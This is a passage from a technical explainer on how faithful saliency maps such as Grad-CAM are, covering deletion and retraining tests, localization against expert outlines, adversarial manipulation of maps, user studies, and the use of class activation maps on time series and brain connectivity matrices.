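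How a test removes patches can decide whether a map looks better than chance. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested saliency maps for a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans. When the researchers replaced patches with a dark value far outside the scans' range, the deletion area was 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for a random order, so Grad-CAM seemed almost useless. When they made the transformer skip the patches instead, the gap widened to 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.512 for the random order. The transformer was right on only 57 percent of the test scans, and stronger models might give different results. A convolutional network has no equally simple way to skip a patch.

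Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of a fall in accuracy occurs because the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs then classified only 0.5 percent of them correctly. The same type of network reached 63.5 percent when trained from scratch on the altered photographs, compared with 76.7 percent when trained on intact ones. The altered photographs still held most of the information needed, and the first network failed because it had never seen such images.

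Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds this retraining into the test. The researchers rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under evaluation, replace the top fraction with the average colour, and train new networks on the result. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking. On three collections of photographs, the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. The study did not include Grad-CAM. ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

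Retraining has its own flaw, because the new network is not the one the map explains. If the original network recognized dogs by their heads and the map correctly marks the heads, a network trained on headless dogs can learn to use the tails, and accuracy may hardly fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence causes this problem, and recommend removing different shares of the pixels to see when accuracy drops. An unfaithful map can also score well. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two pixels, one identical to the label and the other pure noise. A map that always marks the informative pixel gets the best possible ROAR score, even for a network that relies on the noise.

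ROAR also favours blurry maps. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs. Retrained networks still reached 71 percent accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28 percent when a single random rectangle was removed. Neither choice used any information about a network. They then blurred the maps of several explanation methods. Blurring cannot add information about the network either, yet it lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons.

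A class activation map may therefore score well on ROAR because its grid is coarse. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM did slightly better under ROAR than the paper's own, more detailed method. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers smoothed their method's maps. Song and colleagues found that blurring Grad-CAM maps had no clear effect, perhaps because the maps are already smooth.

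### Comparing the map with an expert's outline

Localization scores can be computed without altering the images. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the outline or box a person has drawn around the object. Other scores measure how much of the map's heat lies inside that region. A high score does not show that the network used the region to make its prediction.

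Arun and colleagues scored eight saliency methods in this way on two collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumonia and one for pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung. They treated the heat at each pixel as a prediction that the pixel is diseased and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. The score is high if a map marks most of the diseased pixels and few others, and a perfect score is 1. For pneumothorax, the methods scored between 0.02 and 0.22. U-Net, a network trained on doctors' outlines, scored 0.40.

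For a simpler comparison, Arun and colleagues averaged the outlines from all other patients into one mask and used it for every X-ray, without looking at the image or running a network. This mask scored 0.14, and Grad-CAM was not significantly better. For pneumonia, the average of the boxes around the diseased areas scored 0.47 and beat every method except XRAI, which assigns importance to whole regions instead of single pixels. A moderate localization score may therefore reflect only where a disease usually occurs.

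XRAI located both diseases best, but it failed the same study's randomization test because its maps remained too similar to the originals after the researchers scrambled every layer. Good localization therefore does not show that a map depends on what the network has learned.

Arun and colleagues also tested whether maps are repeatable. They trained the same type of network twice from different random starting points and compared the two maps of each X-ray by SSIM. For pneumothorax, only XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM had an average similarity above 0.5, while two separately trained U-Nets reached 0.98. For pneumonia, Grad-CAM also exceeded 0.5. Low repeatability is a problem for a doctor who wants a stable description of a disease, but it does not prove that either map is unfaithful, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence. The 0.5 cut-off is also only the midpoint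 of the scale.

All eight methods failed at least one of the criteria set by Arun and colleagues, who recommend a network trained for detection or outlining for finding the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues published a larger comparison in 2022, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Akter and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that explanation methods vary widely and agree only partly with the areas experts mark. The networks in these studies predate 2025, but the difference between localization and faithfulness does not depend on their age.

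Akter and colleagues measured both properties in their October 2026 experiment on brain tumours. They compared ordinary training with training that also aimed to keep each scan's Grad-CAM map consistent under flips and crops, and different from the maps of other scans. These added aims did not use the radiologists' outlines. They trained both versions of the network, a ResNet-50, five times, each time holding out a different group of patients for testing. The table gives the averages and standard deviations over these five rounds.

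| Measure | Ordinary training | With the goal for maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications (%) | 93.6 ± 1.9 | 94.9 ± 1.6 |
| Peak of the map inside the tumour (%) | 27.2 ± 3.8 | 36.0 ± 4.0 |
| Heat inside the tumour (%) | 11.2 ± 1.6 | 18.0 ± 2.7 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

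Region removal is like deletion but removes whole patches of similar pixels, 70 per image, in order of average heat. Both localization scores rose by clearly more than the variation between rounds, while the insertion and deletion scores changed by less than that variation.

The results for individual tumour types are no more consistent. For meningiomas, the deletion score improved from 0.69 to 0.41, while the insertion score fell from 0.96 to 0.90. For gliomas, the insertion score rose from 0.81 to 0.92, while the region removal score fell from 0.42 to 0.39. Akter and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how consistent the maps became under flips and crops, the property they had trained for.

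The results for pituitary tumours show that a single score can be misleading. With ordinary training, the peak of the map lay inside the tumour in only 7 percent of these scans, yet the deletion area was 0.07 and the region removal score 0.91, the best of the three tumour types. The insertion area was 0.43, the worst of the three. The network may stop predicting "pituitary" as soon as a scan looks damaged, wherever the damage is, which would make the probability fall quickly during deletion and recover slowly during insertion, whatever the map highlighted.

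This possibility also limits the comparison between the two trainings. Deletion and insertion scores depend on both the map and how the network reacts to missing pixels, and here the networks differed as well as their maps. The three scores therefore give no consistent sign that the second network's maps were more faithful, but they do not rule this out. Removing pixels from each network's images in random order would help to separate the two effects.

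### Changing the map without changing the prediction

A small change to an image can move the map's highlighted regions without changing the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for such changes in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reprints three of their images, one each for the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT. In all three, the predicted label stayed the same while the map shifted to places that a person would not consider relevant.

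This can happen, for example, when a score is the larger of two inputs. If the inputs are 1.00 and 0.99, the score is 1.00 and the whole gradient lies on the first. Raising the second to 1.01 changes the score by only 0.01 but moves the whole gradient to the second. In a deep network with many such switches, an attacker can look for a change to the image that flips many of them without changing the predicted class. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the directions in which an image's map is most fragile can be at right angles to those in which its prediction is most fragile.

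They do not conclude that the explanation methods are at fault. In the example, the gradient correctly shows which input the score depends on, both before and after the change. If the network is this unstable, a faithful map has to be unstable too. Even so, the map is a poor basis for a general claim about the network, because an almost identical image would have supported a different claim.

Changing the network instead of the image can be more serious, because it lets a developer hide what the network relies on. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), Heo and colleagues further adjusted the weights of trained networks so that the maps, including those of Grad-CAM, highlighted different parts of the image while accuracy stayed about the same. To check whether the altered networks might have started to use those parts, they removed pixels step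 by step and measured the effect on the output, as in deletion. If the pixels that mattered to the original network matter just as much to the altered one, only the map has changed.

Manipulating CAM takes no training, because a developer can use the arbitrary zero point that Oh and Noh described. In the earlier example, adding 8 to both classes' weights for the second feature map raises the bottom row of the "cat" map from −2 to 14 and leaves the top row at 6 and 2. The peak moves to the bottom row, while all probabilities stay the same. An auditor who compares the "cat" and "dog" maps would not be misled. Heo and colleagues' method changes the network more thoroughly, and comparing classes may not reveal it.

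Results like these are worst cases, because someone searched for the most harmful change. They do not show how much a map varies between two ordinary photographs of the same object or two scans of the same person.

### When the tests disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts often arise because the tests address different claims. They study three common measures: how well the prediction is preserved when only the marked part of the input remains, how far it falls when that part is removed, and whether the importance values correctly predict how the score changes under many small or large alterations. They prove that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. In their view, the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims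 about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim or how to combine the results, so whoever chooses a test has to justify those choices for their purpose.

In the dog example, insertion tests whether a set of patches is enough for the network to recognize a dog, and map B does better because it needs fewer patches. Deletion tests whether the network stops recognizing a dog when the patches are removed, and here map A does better. A developer should use deletion to check whether a network needs a suspicious cue, and insertion to check whether the cue alone can trigger the class. Averaging the two scores would answer neither question. Eshghi and colleagues also warn against directly comparing scores from different kinds of test.

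Disagreement between two versions of the same test has to be handled differently, because the claim is the same and only the procedure varies. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and a transformer method called Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places in the deletion test with all four ways of removing patches, but their order depended on how the patches were removed. It is reasonable to conclude that both did better than the other five methods on this model, but not that either is better than the other.

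A map that highlights pixels with no effect on the output is unfaithful, even if it passes the randomization test. If a map performs well in the deletion test, it can still be faithful despite missing the tumour and scoring poorly on localization. Failing the randomization test is a reason to distrust a method, but Yona and Greenfeld's results suggest repeating the test on a task where trained and untrained networks should respond to different things.

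Researchers increasingly combine several tests. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) checked Grad-CAM maps of photographs of hand signs with deletion, insertion and weight randomization, because each test addresses a different way a map can mislead. They concluded that their network's predictions depend on the signing hand. Deletion and insertion test this conclusion more directly than randomization does, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong place.

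The most direct test is often an experiment on the hypothesis that a map suggests, as Leavitt and Morcos recommend. It does not require a score for the map. For example, if a map suggests that a network recognizes pneumonia by a metal marker on the X-ray, a researcher can paint over the marker in images of patients with pneumonia and add one to images of healthy people. If the predictions stay the same both times, the hypothesis is wrong, however well the map did in other tests. If they change, the researcher should also make both kinds of edit, at a similar size, elsewhere in the images to check that the network is not just reacting to the retouching.

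## What the human reader adds, and what is lost when the input cannot be read

A heatmap on a photograph works as an explanation because the viewer recognizes what is under the bright patch. The map doesn't contain this information. A person who had the map's grid of numbers without the X-ray would know only that the evidence lay near one corner. Someone has to look at the X-ray and see that the bright patch lies on a metal marker before a researcher can paint over the marker to test the map.

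### From a bright patch to an explanation

The network that distinguished doctors from nurses shows how much the viewer contributes. Selvaraju and colleagues had trained it on 250 pictures of each profession. Their route from the heatmaps to a better network had roughly five steps:

1. Grad-CAM marked some cells of the grid as support for the predicted profession.
2. The researchers looked at the photograph under those cells and recognized a face and a hairstyle.
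3. They found the same things under the heat in other photographs, wherever the person's head happened to be.
4. They knew that faces and hairstyles often reveal a person's sex, and that sex is a poor reason to call someone a nurse.
5. They found the imbalance between men and women in the training pictures, and corrected it by adding female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures per class the same.

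Only the first step uses the network. The heatmap could have highlighted the same area if the network had relied on skin colour or make-up, and the researchers settled on sex because they knew the stereotype. They also had evidence from the network's mistakes, which included labelling several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The rise in accuracy after the correction supports their diagnosis, but the mistakes might have led them to it without Grad-CAM.

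*See What I Mean?* (2025), which models how people understand explanations, describes a similar process for a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. The viewer notices the strongest red region and takes it to be important because they know how heatmaps work. They then combine this with what they know about the model, its data and the explanation method to reach an interpretation.

A viewer can check a map of a photograph in four ways. They can name what is under the highlighted patch and judge whether it is related to the class. They can see where the object begins and ends, which the coarse grid does not show. They can also find the same kind of object in another photograph, even in a different position. These checks tend to expose gross errors, though they do not prove that a map is faithful. For example, if a software fault shifted every map by four cells, the heat would lie beside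 the objects in many pictures, and somebody would probably notice.

Viewers can also read too much into a map. Leavitt and Morcos warn that visual inspection can act as a Rorschach test, in which researchers see what they expect to see. Selvaraju and colleagues report that some of VGG-16's mistakes on ImageNet seemed justifiable once they saw the maps for the wrong answers. The network may have had a reasonable basis for those answers, but a person who knows the class name and looks at a small patch can often find some resemblance. People's expectations are also a poor guide to where a network finds its evidence. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps for 1,374 questions about photographs with the places people had looked to find the answers, the rank correlation was only 0.136, though better than chance.

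In another example from Selvaraju and colleagues, a change too small to see made VGG-16 almost certain that a photograph of a dog and a cat showed an airliner. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the two animals, although the network now gave both classes almost no probability. They present this as a strength of Grad-CAM, since it locates the animals despite the manipulation. But a viewer who saw only those maps would have no reason to suspect that the network's answer was "airliner".

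### What people can do with a heatmap

The original Grad-CAM paper included two experiments with online workers, both using Guided Grad-CAM rather than the plain heatmap. In the first, Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, made a map for one kind and asked 43 workers which kind it showed. The workers were right 61.23 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 percent with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so Grad-CAM helped, but the workers were still often wrong.

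In the other experiment, 54 workers compared VGG-16 with the less accurate AlexNet, using only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to 2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable), the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps help people trust the better network. But the workers may simply have preferred the network whose maps looked more like the object, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it compared only one pair of networks. Most of the effect also appeared with guided backpropagation alone, which later failed the original randomization test.

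In a more recent experiment, *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) showed 43 people heatmaps of ImageNet photographs, each next to a copy of the photograph that revealed only the pixels the heatmap ranked highest. Participants chose between four classes and "not sure". They picked the right class in 91.7 percent of trials with Grad-CAM, and in 81.6 to 89.7 percent with three other methods that revealed equally large areas. This is strong evidence that viewers can recognize an object from fragments, but weak evidence about the network. Participants had to name the object, so any method that uncovered a recognizable part of it would have scored well, whether or not the network used that part. When participants could see the whole photograph and had to choose the clearest and most accurate explanation, they chose Grad-CAM in only 15.2 percent of trials.

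Predicting what a network will do is harder than recognizing an object. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), pixel-level heatmaps helped people learn which features a network was sensitive to, but people who saw them still predicted its output correctly only 60.7 percent of the time. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants received maps of whatever stood out in the image, computed without the network. They predicted the network's decisions less well than they would have with no map, apparently because people look for meaning in a highlighted patch even when it has none.

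In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps on images. Some found that the maps improved performance, but null or harmful effects were quite common, and the choice of explanation method made surprisingly little difference. Maps helped more often when people had to judge the network than when they had to judge the image. The benefits were usually limited to the network's wrong predictions in the first kind of task and to its correct predictions in the second. This may be because viewers can recognize what the map highlights. Heat on an irrelevant object can expose a mistake, while heat on the right object can draw attention to something the person had overlooked.

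Two medical studies fit the second half of this pattern. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 radiographers and students to judge X-rays of arms and hands, first unaided, then with a Grad-CAM map and then with the network's diagnosis. The network was deliberately poor and got only 12 of the 21 examinations right. Its feedback improved accuracy except when the network was wrong and, among students, when the X-ray showed an injury or disease. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 scans without Grad-CAM maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent, and they read about 25 percent faster. Part of the gain may be due to memory, since they had already seen every scan.

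### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

The doctor-and-nurse example suggests that heatmaps can reveal faults a developer was not looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training networks on images in which one class always came with a spurious cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes made it switch to the cue's class more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if it switched at most 10 percent of the time.

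Two hundred people then rated how likely they were to recommend a network that identifies dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and only some knew about the possible cues. The researchers compared four conditions: no explanation; SmoothGrad, a pixel-level heatmap; TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names; and a list of the most influential training images. The table shows the median ratings.

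| Explanation | Sound network, cues unknown | Sound network, cues known | Faulty network, cues unknown | Faulty network, cues known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who did not know about the cues gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 with heatmaps and 4 without any explanation. The difference was statistically significant, but a 3 is only the middle of the scale. Among people with heatmaps, knowing about the cues did not lower the rating further. The only group that rejected the faulty network knew about the cues and used TCAV, which tests a named concept directly, so users do not have to recognize it under a heatmap patch.

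Adebayo and colleagues also examined maps from SmoothGrad and three other pixel-level methods. The maps marked the tag and the stripes when the image contained them and the map was for the right class. A user who does not suspect the tag has no reason to choose such images. The maps also tended to mark the tag for networks that did not rely on it. They were unreliable for the blurred background, which is harder to recognize as a cue because it is not a separate object.

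*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Its evidence is a computed score for how well explanations separate networks with a cue from those without it. Such a score can show that the maps differ in a usable way, but not that a person would notice the difference or understand its cause. Neither study answers the question for class activation maps, because the participants used SmoothGrad heatmaps. Grad-CAM succeeded in the doctor-and-nurse example, but that is a single case, the cue was a face, which people recognize at once, and the stereotype was already well known.

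### Two properties of an input

All these studies used images that people can, to some extent, understand. Other inputs may suit a convolutional network but not a viewer. The network benefits if neighbouring cells are related, because a filter combines adjacent cells, while the viewer has to recognize what a region contains.

Researchers can test whether the arrangement of cells matters by rearranging them in the same random way in every input and retraining the network. If accuracy falls, the original arrangement was useful to the filters. To test whether a person can recognize a region, researchers can show them the region alone and ask what it is, much as Prabhakaran and colleagues did.

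Whether a person can read an input and whether its neighbouring cells are related are separate properties. A doctor can read every cell in a patient's record of age, blood pressure and smoking, for example, even though neighbouring cells may have little to do with each other. The table classifies five other inputs by both properties.

| Input | Are neighbouring cells related? | Can a person recognize a region? | Which check does the viewer lose? |
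|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Yes | Usually | None |
| Electrocardiogram | Yes, along the time axis | Yes, with training | Locating the evidence, if it lies in the rhythm |
| Spectrogram | Yes, along time and frequency | Partly, with training | Seeing where one sound ends and another begins |
| Table turned into an image (DeepInsight) | Yes, by design | No, only look up the columns | Naming the content by sight and seeing its limits |
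| Connectivity matrix | Partly, depending on the order of the nodes | No, only look up the edges | Naming the content by sight and seeing its limits |

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity as a curve, in which each normal beat has a sharp spike between smaller waves. If a class activation map highlights the stretch just after a spike, a cardiologist can name that stretch and knows that a raised curve there may indicate a heart attack. Most other people could not name it. The map helps even a cardiologist less when the evidence is an irregular rhythm, because the sign is then the uneven spacing between spikes, and the map may highlight spikes that look normal or the flat parts between them.

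A spectrogram shows a sound's energy at each moment (across) and each frequency (upwards). Sounds in a spectrogram do not behave like objects in a photograph. A single sung note appears as several separate lines, one above the other, and two simultaneous sounds can add up in the same cell, whereas a solid object hides what is behind it. A viewer therefore cannot simply outline the source of a highlighted patch, but can sometimes identify it by ear, by filtering out everything outside the patch and playing the rest.

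DeepInsight turns each row of a table into an image so that a convolutional network can process it. If the rows are patients and the columns are genes, the method gives each gene a fixed position, places genes with similar activity patterns close together, and uses a patient's values as the brightness of the pixels. Several genes may share one pixel. The image has the local structure that filters need, but a person sees only speckles. A viewer can list the genes under a hot patch, but cannot see whether the heat belongs to all of them or has spread from one gene to its neighbours. In a photograph, the viewer could see that heat had spread from a bird to the sky.

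Recognition also depends on the viewer. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) argues that saliency maps are often "semantically unclear" even on ordinary images, and proposes sketching the evidence instead of marking its location. For skin lesions, the sketches showed disease symptoms more coherently and better supported diagnosis by laypeople. A dermatologist may be able to name what a saliency map highlights on the skin, but a layperson needs the explanation to name it.

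### Time series as an intermediate case

A time series is a sequence of numbers ordered by time, such as a year of temperatures. People can see its shape when it is plotted, but may not know what the shape means. *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) applied CAM to such data. The network slides filters along the time axis in three layers and ends with global average pooling, so CAM works as it does on images, but gives one value per time step instead of one per grid cell.

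The network has no pooling between its layers, so the map has the same resolution as the series. Its filters cover 8, 5 and 3 time steps, so each value in the last feature maps has a receptive field of 14 steps. A hot spot can therefore be traced to a short stretch of the curve, much more precisely than in VGG-16.

The simpler of the two examples in the paper uses CBF, an artificial dataset named after its cylinder, bell and funnel shapes. The network made no errors on the test data. Wang and colleagues report that its maps highlighted a sharp drop for one class, a sharp rise followed by a gradual decline for another, and a long plateau for the last. These descriptions are convincing because people designed the classes around such shapes and the reader can compare the maps with the design.

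The explanation is less clear in the other example, which uses the changing brightness of stars. Two of the classes have similar brightness curves. Wang and colleagues observe that the map for one is spread evenly and that the map for the other has less weight on the smooth decline. An astronomer might relate this to the physics of the stars, but other readers can see which part of the curve is highlighted without learning why it separates the classes.

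A series with several variables adds another difficulty because the map has only one value per time step, as *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018) points out. In a twelve-lead electrocardiogram, whose leads record the heart from different angles, the map shows when the evidence occurred but not in which lead.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well people read heatmaps on curves without prior knowledge to guide them. They generated irregular curves of 200 time steps and added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) of 30 steps at a random position. A simulated AI always classified the curves by this feature. The rest of each curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the feature was hard to find without the heatmap. The heatmap showed where the feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. After 20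 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

With fully correct heatmaps, the 51 participants averaged 69 percent, where chance was 50. Some did very well, while others stayed near chance. Twenty-three reached at least 80 percent, and only 14 could describe the rule correctly. Most of the others named something else, such as the overall trend or the position of the heat. All of them could see the curve under the heat, and the rule was very simple, but they lacked any idea of which features of a curve might matter. People looking at photographs usually have such an idea.

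Readers also had trouble recognizing a bad map. In other groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the heat so that only part of it covered the decisive feature. Average accuracy fell to 54.4 percent with a 70 percent overlap and to 52.5 percent with a 55 percent overlap, both close to chance. Yet 40 and 37 percent of these participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent of those with correct maps. Many readers could not predict the classifier even when the map was entirely correct. The study cannot show how much the correct maps helped, because it used no real network and had no group without heatmaps.

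### Whether names make a matrix readable

Unlike the curves in this experiment, a connectivity matrix has rows and columns with meaningful names. A brain researcher who sees heat where "posterior cingulum" meets "medial frontal gyrus" may recognize two parts of the default mode network, a group of regions associated with rest. Researchers can also use the names to group edges into larger units. Leming and Suckling (2020), in *Stochastic encoding of graphs in deep learning allows for complex analysis*, divided the brain into 116 regions and selected three networks of ten regions each before examining their classifier. Each network contains 45 of the matrix's 6,670 edges, which a reader can consider together instead of cell by cell.

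A matrix has an advantage over a photograph. The same cell stands for the same edge in every person, so researchers can average the maps of thousands of people. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that pixels in different photographs don't correspond in this way. A face may be on the left in one photograph and on the right in another, and a viewer has to recognize that both are faces.

These benefits are real, but a name identifies only the source of a value, and the reader must still know what the value means. A doctor who reads "age: 83" in the patient's record knows that this is old and which diseases become more likely with age. A researcher who reads that the connection between the right visual and left motor regions is 0.1 needs a table of typical values to know whether this is unusual, and a theory to know what it implies. Leming and Suckling write that there is no consensus on how to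 interpret these networks neurophysiologically. They also contrast biological data, where the truth is unknown, with maps of images, which they call "straightforward to verify by a human observer". But an observer can verify only what is under the highlighted patch of an image, not whether the network used it. In a matrix, the observer cannot even verify what is under the patch by looking at it.

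Names can also make a map too easy to explain. Leming and Suckling's classifier distinguished men from women. They list earlier reports of sex differences in the amygdala, hypothalamus, cerebellum, temporal sulcus, parietal lobe, visual cortex and several frontal and limbic regions. They also note that small samples and differing methods make these studies hard to compare. A reader could use such a long list to find a published result that matches many possible maps, including wrong ones. Agreement with the literature is still some evidence, especially if researchers state in advance which edges they expect to matter. It is much weaker evidence if they search for a matching study after seeing the map.

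Suppose a software error shifts the list of region names by one row, so that every hot edge is labeled with the wrong regions. A comparable shift on a photograph would move the heat off the objects, and viewers would probably notice. In the matrix, the wrong names look as orderly as the right ones, so a researcher could write a plausible account of them without discovering the mistake.

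## How filter shape and row order enter the map of a connectivity matrix

The row order of a connectivity matrix is a convention, and nothing in the matrix shows what it should be, so a misaligned list of region names can go unnoticed. The filters of a convolutional network combine entries that this order places side by side. Row order and filter shape therefore both influence which edges a map highlights together.

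### From a scan to a table

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) follows brain activity indirectly, through changes in the oxygen content of the blood. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable deep learning for functional MRI-based auxiliary diagnosis of major depressive disorder*, turned such scans into connectivity matrices in four steps that are typical of the field:

1. At most hospitals, the scanner recorded the whole brain every two seconds, about 200 times in all. Software corrected for head movements, aligned each brain with a standard template and kept only slow fluctuations, between 0.01 and 0.1 hertz.
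2. An atlas divided the brain into 116 regions. Averaging the signal over all voxels in a region gave one time series per region.
3. For each pair of regions, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two series.
4. They rescaled the correlations to bring their distribution closer to a normal one, and set the diagonal to zero.

The correlation in the third step is Pearson's. If x_i(t) is the signal of region i at time t, measured as a deviation from its own average, then

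```
r(i, j) = Σ_t x_i(t) × x_j(t) / sqrt( Σ_t x_i(t)² × Σ_t x_j(t)² )
```

Suppose region A has the values 1, 2, 3, 2 at four moments and region B has 2, 4, 6, 4. They rise and fall together, so their correlation is 1, although B's signal is twice as strong. Region C has the values 2, 1, 2, 3, which follow the same pattern as A one step later, and its correlation with A is 0. So an edge measures only whether two regions change at the same moment.

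Researchers make other choices at each step. Leming, Górriz and Suckling (2020), in *Ensemble deep learning on large, mixed-site fMRI datasets in autism*, split the signals into four frequency bands and gave their network a separate matrix for each, much as a colour image has separate channels for red, green and blue. The atlas determines the size of the matrix. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Graph Convolutional Network Built by Multiscale Atlases for Brain Disorder Diagnosis*, divided the same brains into 100 to 500 regions, which gave matrices with 4,950 to 124,750 edges. Structural connectivity matrices look similar but contain other measurements, such as the number of nerve fibre tracts that software traces between two regions.

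The atlas also sets the order of the rows. In the atlas that Li and colleagues used, the left and right postcentral gyri are numbers 57 and 58. An atlas that listed the whole left hemisphere first would place them far apart in the matrix for the same brain. Researchers can list the regions in any order, as long as they use the same order for the rows, the columns and every person's matrix.

### Square filters and the order of the rows

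In the earlier table of four regions, which lists the visual regions first, a filter of two by two cells in the upper right corner covers the four edges between visual and motor regions. If all four of its weights are 1, the result is 0.6. Now list the two left regions first and then the two right ones:

| | Left visual | Left motor | Right visual | Right motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left visual | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
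| Left motor | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Right visual | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Right motor | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The same filter in the same corner now covers the edges between the hemispheres, so it gives 1.7 even though no edge has changed.

In *BrainNetCNN*, Kawahara, Brown and colleagues (2017) therefore consider square filters unsuitable for such matrices. They count two edges as neighbours if they share a region, which places them in the same row or column. In a matrix of 116 regions, every edge has 228 such neighbours. A three-by-three filter centred on an edge covers only four of them, along with four entries from other rows and columns. *Metastable neural dynamics underlies cognitive performance across multiple behavioural paradigms* adds that a pattern in the matrix does not keep its meaning when it moves, whereas a face remains a face anywhere in a photograph.

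The coarse grid of a class activation map makes the problem worse. Suppose a network with square filters and pooling ends in feature maps of seven by seven cells. When the map is enlarged to the size of a 116 by 116 matrix, each cell covers a block of about 275 entries, which all get the same value, apart from any smoothing between blocks. In the atlas of Li and colleagues, regions 51 to 66 would fall into the same row of cells, including the middle occipital gyrus, which processes visual information, and the postcentral gyrus, which processes touch. If the network relied on a single edge of one region, the map would also highlight edges of the other.

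Hu, Meng and colleagues (2020) used a network of this kind in *Interpretable multimodal fusion networks reveal mechanisms of brain cognition*. Its filters measured seven by seven, five by five and three by three cells, and pooling reduced a matrix of 264 by 264 entries to grids of 33 by 33 and then 11 by 11. Each cell stands for 64 entries in the first grid and 576 in the second. The researchers still interpreted the enlarged maps as showing individual connections. They had sharpened the maps with guided backpropagation, so any detail finer than the grid came from that method, whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights.

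The conventional order may matter little to a network's accuracy. Roffet, Deco and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning and whole-brain networks for biomarker discovery*, turned simulated signals from 80 brain regions into images and trained a network to recover the settings of the simulation. They then retrained it ten times with the regions in different random orders. The average error rose only from 6.93 to 7.12. The anatomical order did better than all ten random ones, so it probably helped a little. The inputs were signals over time, not connectivity matrices, but the result suggests that many different orders can give nearly the same accuracy. A coarse map from each of these networks would group the regions differently.

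### Filters as long as a row

A filter that covers a whole row removes the dependence on order. It has one weight for each region, so if the regions are reordered, the weights can be reordered to match and the result stays the same. *Resting State fMRI Functional Connectivity-Based Classification Using a Convolutional Neural Network Architecture* describes a network for 499 regions. Each filter in its first layer is 1 by 499 cells and summarizes all the edges of one region in a single number. Filters of 499 by 1 cells then combine these numbers across regions.

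BrainNetCNN has three types of layer. With A(i, j) for the entry in row i and column j, and leaving out the bias and the ReLU-like step that follows, they compute

```
edge-to-edge:    out(i, j) = Σ_k [ r_k × A(i, k) + c_k × A(k, j) ]
edge-to-node:    out(i)    = Σ_k   r_k × A(i, k)
node-to-graph:   out       = Σ_i   w_i × in(i)
```

The edge-to-edge filter is cross-shaped. For the edge between regions i and j, it sums all entries in row i and column j, each multiplied by a learned weight. The software calculates one number per row and one per column, copies each number along its row or column, and adds the two resulting tables. The output is the same size as the input, so several such layers can be stacked. The edge-to-node layer then reduces each table to one value per region, and the node-to-graph layer reduces these values to a single number.

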